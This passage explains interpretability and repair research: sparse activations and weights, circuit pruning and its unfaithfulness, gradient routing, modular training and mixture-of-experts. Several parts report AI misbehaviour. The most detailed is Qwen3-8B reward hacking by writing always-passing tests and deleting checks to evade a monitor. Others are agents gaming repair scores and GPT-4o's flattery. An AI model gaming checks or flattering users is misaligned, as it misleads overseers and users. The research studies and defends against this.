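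The study is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault quickly and cheaply once they have reliable ways to measure it. However, much of a "mitigated" fault can remain. For sycophancy, the fault behind the GPT-4o withdrawal, the best method left about three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training, and their checks could have missed damage to abilities outside the three areas they measured. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

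The agents started with a named fault and several tests for it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o before the April 2025 update, and its published guidelines discouraged flattery, but its release tests did not cover it. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding such tests and promised to treat flattery and similar behaviour as grounds for stopping a release. Agents can only improve a score that someone has defined, so Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults among the main obstacles to automated repair.

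### When repair comes too late

Repair can prevent the next failure but not undo harm already done. If the hospital in the pneumonia example had sent patients with asthma home, a later correction would not have brought back those who died. GPT-4o's flattery could encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI could not reverse what users did before the rollback. Where one failure can cause serious and permanent harm, developers have to find the fault before release or limit what the model can do.

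A rollback also requires control over every copy of the model. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could replace it for everybody. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep and run their own copies. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back GPT-4o if it had been open-source. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a user could fine-tune the fault back in. Wang and colleagues needed only 6,000 bad examples to make GPT-4o misaligned.

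Other failures continue because nobody reports them. If a network wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant usually can't tell that the decision was an error, and a user who enjoys flattery may give it a thumbs-up. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for unknown faults in ChatGPT by examining how users respond to it. This can uncover failures that users notice but never report, such as a mistake that someone corrects before carrying on. It is less likely to help when the user is satisfied with a wrong answer, because the conversation looks like a success.

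## Sparse connections and activations

Debugging would be easier if a developer could follow a behaviour from input to output through a few neurons, the way the doctor in Davis's example followed MYCIN's rules. But in an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. Some designers therefore train networks in which most of the connections, or most of the activations, are exactly zero.

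### Why fewer connections should help

If each neuron takes input from 1,000 neurons in the layer before it, an inspector who traces one output back through three layers has a billion paths to consider (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). With only five inputs per neuron, there are 125 paths.

A short path still explains little if each neuron on it represents several concepts, as happens in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats superposition as compression, in which a small network approximates a larger one that has a separate neuron for each concept. Designers can try to train the larger network directly, giving it many neurons with few connections each.

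Limiting connections also makes a network less likely to spread a concept across many neurons. If 50 neurons share a concept, each later neuron that uses it may need 50 weights to read it, rather than the one weight needed when a single neuron holds the concept. When training allows each neuron only a handful of nonzero weights, a concept shared by many neurons is hard to read.

A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. For example, two neurons could store dogs as (0.7, 0.7) and boats as (0.7, −0.7). They have enough space to store both concepts without interference, but the first neuron responds equally to each. A limit on connections should discourage this arrangement too, because each concept uses two neurons where one would do.

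### SoLU

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable by changing the *activation function*, which converts a neuron's summed input into its activation. The hidden neurons in the loan network used max(0, x), which treats each neuron separately. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, the neurons of a layer compete with one another:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

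Each xᵢ is multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, and the fractions for the whole layer add up to 1. In a layer of four neurons with inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's fraction is 0.95, so its activation is 3.8 and the others stay at zero. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 1, each neuron gets a fraction of 0.25 and an activation of 0.25. The inputs add up to 4 in both cases, but the activations add up to 3.8 in the first case and only 1 in the second. This creates pressure during training to represent a concept with one neuron.

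In blind experiments, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for 35% of the neurons in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

SoLU by itself made the models perform like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a *layer normalisation* step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, but this partly undoes the effect of SoLU. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out pattern to a quarter of its size, the normalisation enlarges it again, and later layers receive it at full strength. The researchers were examining the activations before this step, where such a pattern looks negligible. They found evidence that the models did carry some concepts in this way, so SoLU had made some concepts easier to read and others harder. They still considered it a net gain, because people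 could understand many more neurons than before.

### Forcing activations to zero

A network can't encode a concept in small activations if those activations are exactly zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model with five layers of 8,192 neurons each. For each token, they set all but the eight most active neurons in each layer to zero. They trained the model on short children's stories written by GPT-4.

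The researchers measured readability by having another language model describe what activates a neuron and then use this description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well (guessing would score 50%). An ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 67%, so most of the gain came from the sparse activations, not the extra neurons.

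The extra neurons were needed to maintain performance. From 35 trained models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the layers, as a multiple of a basic size, and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. This suggests that sparse activations need not cost much performance, but the estimate comes from tiny models that write simple stories.

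Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process, training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each ordinary neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One ordinary neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and the verbs that follow "they". This is unusually direct evidence that compression causes superposition, because the researchers knew the separate concepts before compression mixed them. They also found that a sparse autoencoder recovered the sparse layer's true directions poorly, with an average similarity of 0.47 out of 1, even though the layer had exactly the structure that sparse autoencoders assume.

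### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Sparse activations make neurons easier to label, but each neuron can still connect to all the others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of the connections as well. (This team at OpenAI is separate from the Gao and colleagues who wrote the survey of intrinsic interpretability.)

Their models are *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its layers read from this list and add to it. Each position in the list is a *channel*. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. They alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, which process each token separately.

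Gao and colleagues trained these models to predict Python code. After each training step, the program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it could keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, it would keep 0.9 and −1.2. The next step can still change a weight that is now zero, so a removed connection can return if its weight grows large enough to displace another.

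Training started with all the weights, and the researchers then steadily lowered the number allowed to be nonzero, usually over the first half of training. Lowering it gradually helped the models learn. By the end, about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers also mildly limited the activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point in the network.

One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens based only on the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and without it the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow one another.

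### Isolating a circuit

A *circuit* is the set of neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour. To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, the right choice depends on whether a variable was created as a set or a string of text.

For each task they *pruned* the model, switching off as many parts as possible while keeping its answers good. The parts, or nodes, are individual neurons and the channels that layers read or write. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation from the training data, whatever the input. The search for a circuit minimises

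task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how much each additional node counts against the circuit. A switch is either on or off, so a slight change to its setting usually has no effect and gives the search no direction. The researchers therefore calculated gradients as if the switch were a smooth curve. They aimed for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

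The circuits in a sparse model were, on average, roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, meaning that the two models predicted ordinary Python code about equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit for a task, the model did much worse on that task.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding neurons while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, so a developer can recover some of the lost ability by making the model wider. The wider model has more possible positions for its connections and fewer connections per neuron.

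Removing weights after training doesn't have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained image network made its circuits larger. Gao and colleagues imposed the limit during training, so their models could learn computations that fit within it.

The comparison with dense models may also depend on how researchers look for circuits. Arora and Wu (2026) argue that circuits made of an ordinary language model's neurons can be about as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, contrary to the common belief that neurons are a poor basis for tracing circuits. If Arora and Wu are right, dense models are easier to trace than that belief implies, and sparse training has less of an advantage.

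### Closing a string

In Python, quoted text must end with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The circuit that handles this in one of the sparse models has 12 nodes and 9 edges (connections), few enough to draw on a whiteboard.

In the first layer, one neuron is active for either kind of opening mark. Gao and colleagues call it the quote detector. Another neuron, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head has to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end of the text. The head gives each earlier token t a share of its attention

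aₜ = e^(q × kₜ) / (sum of e^(q × k) over all the tokens)

and outputs the sum of aₜ × vₜ. Here the key kₜ comes from the quote detector, the value vₜ comes from the type classifier, and the query q is a constant.

Suppose there are ten tokens, and q × k is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at the other nine. Since e⁶ is about 403, the opening mark gets 403/412, or 98%, of the attention. Suppose also that its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark. The head then outputs about 0.98 for a double mark, which raises the score of a closing double mark, and about −0.98 for a single mark, which favours a closing single mark.

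This is close to a rule that a programmer could check against the definition of Python. It also helps an engineer find the cause of a failure. If the model closed a string with the wrong quotation mark, the engineer could see whether the detector missed the opening mark, the classifier got its type wrong, or the attention went to another token.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The remaining 32 may serve other behaviours. Gao and colleagues checked one node across the whole range of training data and found that it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example because it was unusually clean. They also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these seemed simple, and each took a researcher about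 a day.

### Predicting a failure on long lists

In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing square brackets at its end, so the model must track how deeply the lists are nested. The circuit for this task detects the opening bracket that starts each list, and an attention head then averages the detector's output over all tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold to decide between one closing bracket and two.

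The average is less reliable than the bracket count a programmer would use, because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two brackets. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model uses only one.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. They also predicted that extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would raise the average, and such a comment made the model close the list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

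A test set of short lists would have given the model a good score. Reading the circuit showed the researchers which further tests to run, so they did not have to wait for a programmer to report broken code. Their account of the circuit also correctly predicted how the whole model would behave on new inputs, which is stronger evidence for the account than the circuit's small size.

The researchers chose the task before they found the fault. The circuit uses six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, so an inspector who had not thought of nested lists would probably have missed the fault.

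### A replication finds misleading circuits

In February 2026 a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication of the main experiments, using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. The circuits also looked readable. The researcher then tested their *faithfulness*, meaning how well they matched what the full models computed.

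In one task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue with "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this. The researcher then changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. There was no reason for the original model to have learned this behaviour, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

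Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned model. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. In the pronoun task, an attention head that had focused on the name in the full model spread its attention evenly in the pruned one. An inspector who labelled these parts from the pruned model would have described the full model wrongly.

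Results also varied between pruning runs. In another task, the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The researcher pruned using only sentences with one man's name and one woman's. On these sentences, a circuit is right whether it matches the first name's gender or chooses the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

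The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability because they used the other rule. Underspecification can therefore affect the explanation as well as the model.

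Normalisation is part of the cause, as it was with SoLU. A few nodes that contribute only slightly to the right answer can dominate after pruning, because normalisation enlarges whatever remains. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scale made the circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it is not a complete solution.

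The researcher who ran the replication usually set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't show how many of OpenAI's circuits are misleading. According to the researcher, they show that the pruning method is flawed but reveal little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues had warned that their test of faithfulness was imperfect. The failures they predicted in the complete bracket model remain good evidence, because those tests involved no pruning.

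### Describing individual weights

Sparse models can also be studied without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters across text resembling the model's full training data, rather than on a chosen task.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short computer functions, each of which tries to describe where the weight matters. The program scores each function by restoring the weight only at the places it picks out:

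recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss with the weight deleted − original loss)

The program then restores the weight everywhere except those places and calculates the same figure. To pass, a description must have a recovery of at least 75% in the places it picks out and at most 25% elsewhere, and it may not pick out more than half of the text.

For example, one weight in OpenAI's model matters at the words "import" and "from", which Python programs use to load other code. Deleting it raised the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at these two words removed the entire increase, and restoring it everywhere else removed none.

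A description can fit one sample of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each one again on new samples.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

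The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the results on one sample. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap. The two models from the replication are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the order of the four models did not change.

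Reading a neuron's individual weights can add detail to its label. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

This method avoids the main weakness of pruning, because it changes one weight at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact. But describing when a weight matters does not explain what it does in those cases. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation, because they count zero weights as trivially interpretable. About 98–99% of the weights in these models are zero, so nearly all of the weights they count as explained are zeros. Of the weights that do something, 85% or more failed the strict test. Some of these may have a clear role that the method can't express, since its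 descriptions refer mostly to a token and its close neighbours.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Scattered weights don't form solid blocks, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training also has to account for the weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become nonzero again.

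Better software would make scattered weights more efficient, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not make them as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Llama 3.3, the model in the AuditBench experiments, has 70 billion weights, roughly a thousand times as many. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists both the inefficiency and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

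Complex behaviour is a further difficulty. In a forum post about the work, leogao (2025) says that developers will probably never be able to train the most capable models directly this way, and that the aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. A reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked how the method would deal with the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people would need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

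### Bridges to ordinary models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests that researchers could get around this inefficiency by finding more efficient ways to train interpretable models or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and connected them with *bridges*. At each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse.

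Training penalises errors in this translation. It also runs mixtures of the two models, in which the computation starts in one, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. The result should match the dense model's own output. This pushes the sparse model to follow the dense model's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to the value it would have had for a single quotation mark. A bridge translated this change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

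These are two preliminary examples in a dense model with only four layers. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another also applies here, because the sparse model can differ from the dense one in cases nobody has checked. The bridges at least let researchers make a change in one model and see whether it has the expected effect in the other.

To limit the compute needed, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. Developers would have to choose the behaviour in advance and would still need other methods to look for faults outside it.

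## Keeping knowledge in separate, removable parts

A developer who knows in advance which capability will matter can decide during training where in the network to put it. Suppose a company doesn't want the public to use its language model's knowledge of viruses. If this knowledge sits in a known group of neurons, an inspector can ask virology questions with the group switched on, then off, and measure how much worse the answers get. The inspector can also check that answers about law or cooking stay the same. The company can then release the model without the group.

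In an ordinary network, developers have to find unwanted knowledge after training and try to delete it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this is extremely hard once a model has a capability. For example, a model may do badly on virology questions after the deletion but recover after a little fine-tuning, which suggests the deletion only suppressed the knowledge.

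### Separate structure and separate function

A network is modular in structure if its neurons form clusters with few connections between them. It is modular in function if each cluster does one job. Designers can encourage modular structure by assigning neurons to clusters before training and penalising the weights that cross between clusters:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of |w| over all weights w between clusters)

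With λ at 0.01, a connection between clusters with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the loss, so it is worth keeping only if it lowers the task loss by more than that. Connections within a cluster are not penalized, so the network can stay dense there, unlike the sparse models in the previous section.

The formula doesn't determine what each cluster does. Suppose a loan network has two clusters with no connections between them, adds up their scores and approves anyone with a total above zero. Each cluster could learn the bank's entire policy and supply half of every total. Removing one would then halve the totals without changing any decisions.

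Training can also lower the penalty without reducing the flow of information. If one cluster's activations become ten times larger and the weights leading out of it become ten times smaller, the other cluster receives the same signal, but the penalty falls to a tenth. An inspector therefore has to test what each cluster does, for example by removing it, even if the connections between them look weak.

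### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control function directly, by choosing which part of a network learns from which data. To isolate virology, a developer would:

1. Label the training examples that concern virology and reserve some neurons for them.
2. Let the network make its predictions as usual, with all its neurons.
3. Use a mask to control which weights each example can change.
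4. Set the reserved neurons to zero after training.

In its simplest form, the third step is

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

An example can change a weight only where the mask is 1. For a virology example, the mask is 1 for the reserved neurons' weights and 0 for all others, so the other neurons still help predict the virology text but don't learn from it.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a code, here 32 numbers long, and then rebuilds the picture from it. The digits 0 to 4 could affect training only through the top 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. The researchers also penalised large code values and correlations between the two halves.

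To check the separation, they trained a second decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half of the code alone, without letting it change the code. It rebuilt 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. The table compares its average error per pixel with the errors from other ways of training the autoencoder.

| How the researchers trained the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
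|---|---|---|
| All digits, with routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| All digits, with penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only 5–9, with a penalty on code size | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Only 5–9, with neither routing nor penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last row shows that removing data from training may not stop a network from encoding it. An autoencoder that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 produced codes from which a decoder could rebuild them just as well as the others, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing needed the penalties for a related reason. Without them, in a version with a separate decoder for each group of digits, the bottom half held enough information to rebuild both groups. Cloud and colleagues call this separation of digits "unnatural", and got less striking pictures with other settings.

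### Learning from incomplete labels

The main argument for routing is that it can still work when developers fail to label some of the unwanted data. If they could label all of it, they could leave it out of training instead. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed only the word "California" to a single channel. After training, this channel was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California.

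Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Once training on labelled examples has created a useful feature in the reserved part, that feature also helps the network predict related unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same feature.

The researchers tested absorption by training a model with 28 million weights on children's stories, about a fifth of which mentioned trees or woods. They added 64 neurons to each of five layers, routed the words typical of these stories to the added neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. When some of the tree stories were unlabelled, deleting the neurons removed more of the model's ability to predict tree stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did.

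DEMix, another method in the comparison, gave tree stories their own subnetwork and ran only one subnetwork at a time. It failed unless every tree story was labelled, because unlabelled stories went through the other subnetwork, which then had to learn about trees by itself. DEMix's structure was more clearly separated, but routing separated the knowledge better because both of its parts contributed to every prediction.

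Deleting the neurons also damaged the model's writing. Cloud and colleagues gave two models the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree." A model trained without tree stories wrote fluently about an oak called Bob who went shopping for thread. The model with deleted neurons continued, "So one day it got a yummy."

In a larger model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 virology-related words to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The researchers repaired the general damage with a short round of fine-tuning, then trained the model on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge came back. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This is evidence of some separation, but the deletion alone was far from selective.

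### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this damage. The original version blocked the training signal at the activations, which also distorted the updates to earlier layers. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the updates normally, then discards those that unwanted data would make outside the reserved part. Examples that are clearly harmless train the network with the reserved part switched off, so the network learns to work without that part. Uncertain examples train the whole network normally.

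Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. Less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect reached the rest of the network, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. The share that reached the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. They also found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, which supports the absorption explanation.

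They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each block of layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed the articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

The results are easiest to compare as compute penalties. A 99% penalty on biology means the model predicts biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute.

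| Subject of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Selective masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology and kept far more of that neighbouring knowledge. Both filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because filtering freed training time for other articles. A developer with reasonably accurate labels might therefore prefer the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues argue, however, that larger models learn from fewer examples, so the articles a filter misses could matter more.

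To test whether the models still had knowledge of biology, researchers fine-tuned them on a mixture of biology and other text. After selective masking, a model needed 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, to match an ordinary model. A model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 350 steps, and one trained on weakly filtered data needed 325. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished network's internal response to unwanted text, needed only 50. Selective masking was therefore about as hard to reverse as leaving the data out.

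Even before the removal, the model had an 85% penalty on biology because so few of its weights could learn from biology articles. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to study the removable part. Looser masking and a larger reserved part cut the penalty before removal to 30%, and the penalty after removal was still 88%.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many language models already contain separate subnetworks, which designers introduced to save computation. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers consist of several subnetworks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router picks experts 3 and 7 for an input x, the layer's output is

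g₃ × E₃(x) + g₇ × E₇(x)

where E₃(x) and E₇(x) are the experts' outputs and g₃ and g₇ are weights set by the router. With 64 experts in the layer, the other 62 do no work on this token.

The experts don't necessarily match subjects people would recognise. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, designers usually train the router to spread the load evenly instead of making the division meaningful. If a layer sends each token to one of eight equally used experts, each expert handles 12.5% of the text. If only 1% of the text is about virology, an expert devoted to it would be idle most of the time, so training pushes the router to send it other text too.

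Giving a model more experts can make each expert more specialised. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an image model with 32 experts, one of which handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. The researchers switched off one expert at a time to see which kinds of picture the model got wrong. As they raised the number of experts to 1,024, the errors were increasingly confined to a single kind of picture.

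MONET, a design for language models, takes this further by building hundreds of thousands of tiny experts from a compact set of weights. In a simplified example, a model could store 500 first halves and 500 second halves, then pair these 1,000 pieces to form 250,000 experts. MoE-X instead makes each expert easier to read by using an activation function that sets many of its neurons to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues note that both designs still depend on the router, and with as many experts as in MONET, some may be used too rarely to learn anything. Researchers have so far tested MONET only at small or moderate size.

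Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may also have neurons that are easier to interpret than those in dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts in both kinds of model. Probes that read a single neuron were often nearly perfect in the mixture models but did much worse in the dense models, where they needed several neurons. This suggests that the mixture models have less superposition, but it doesn't show that one expert holds all of the model's knowledge about a concept. A developer who wants to remove a subject still has to find all the experts that contribute to it.

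*EMO* (2026) tries to group experts by subject without labels. In a standard model, the router selects experts for each token independently, so one document can use many of them. EMO's router first selects a pool of experts for the whole document, then selects each token's experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, the experts in a pool tend to specialise in the same subject. This is meant to let a developer run only the experts for one subject. The developer still has to find out what each group has learned, which may not match the subject an inspector wants to isolate.

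### Modules that developers can switch on

In 2026 researchers combined added modules with gradient routing. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted to let a company give different users different capabilities, such as virology for a vaccine laboratory but not for the public. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every block of layers:

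output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text about a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes trains the core too (in 30% of batches in one experiment). Training the core too helps the model learn the subject but weakens the separation. On general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

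Roland and colleagues tested a model with 26 million weights on stories in 48 categories, four of which had their own modules. They measured performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. The average for the categories they kept was 95%, compared with 96% for separate models trained on filtered data. When they kept only "Alien Encounters", the model scored 61% on "A Deadline or Time Limit", compared with 65% for filtering. Even a model that had never seen a story about a deadline could predict one fairly well, because it had learned most of the language from other stories.

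The researchers also isolated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. In models of up to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects grew with size. One GRAM run replaced five filtered ones. However, Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, says it has not tried GRAM at the scale of the most advanced models or used it in any version of Claude. The tests also measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task.

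### Removing a habit of cheating

Routing can also isolate a behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a puzzle where it must reach a target number using each number in a list once. The model wrote both a solution and the test that checked it, so it could earn the full reward by writing a test that always passed.

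The monitor in this experiment recognised only that trick. When Ward and colleagues penalised the attempts it flagged, the model stopped using the trick but learned another. In about 26% of attempts, the model removed the check that each number was used only once. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to the finished model, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor flags an attempt as suspected cheating, training changes only the second set. Other attempts change both. Flagging does not change the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. The researchers also trained the first set alone on programming problems where cheating was impossible.

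Before the researchers removed the discardable set, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzle that ruled out cheating. A model trained without any safeguard cheated in most attempts. When the researchers let every attempt train both sets and then discarded one, the model solved about as many puzzles as with GRAFT but still cheated in about 22% of attempts. Routing therefore removed the remaining cheating but did not produce the gain in solved puzzles.

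A similar experiment with a 32-billion-weight model used recorded coding sessions, some of which contained cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it. Still, Ward and colleagues chose tasks with known ways to cheat and designed the main experiment's monitor to catch one of them. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, a simpler method, which adds an instruction to the prompt during training and leaves it out afterwards, did equally well. Alex Cloud is an author of all four studies of gradient routing described here, so they are not independent tests of the idea.

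### Where separation fails

Developers have to decide before or during training what to isolate. Absorption can make up for missed examples of a subject they have named, but not for a fault nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, and it would have needed a way to recognise flattery in the training data to route it to a separate part of the network. Afterwards, it could have tried fine-tuning with added neurons, as in GRAFT, but this would have left the original network unchanged.

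Many abilities also overlap. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Removing all of this knowledge would make the model useless to a biology student, but if most of it stays in the core, a user may be able to work out the rest. Anthropic says some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

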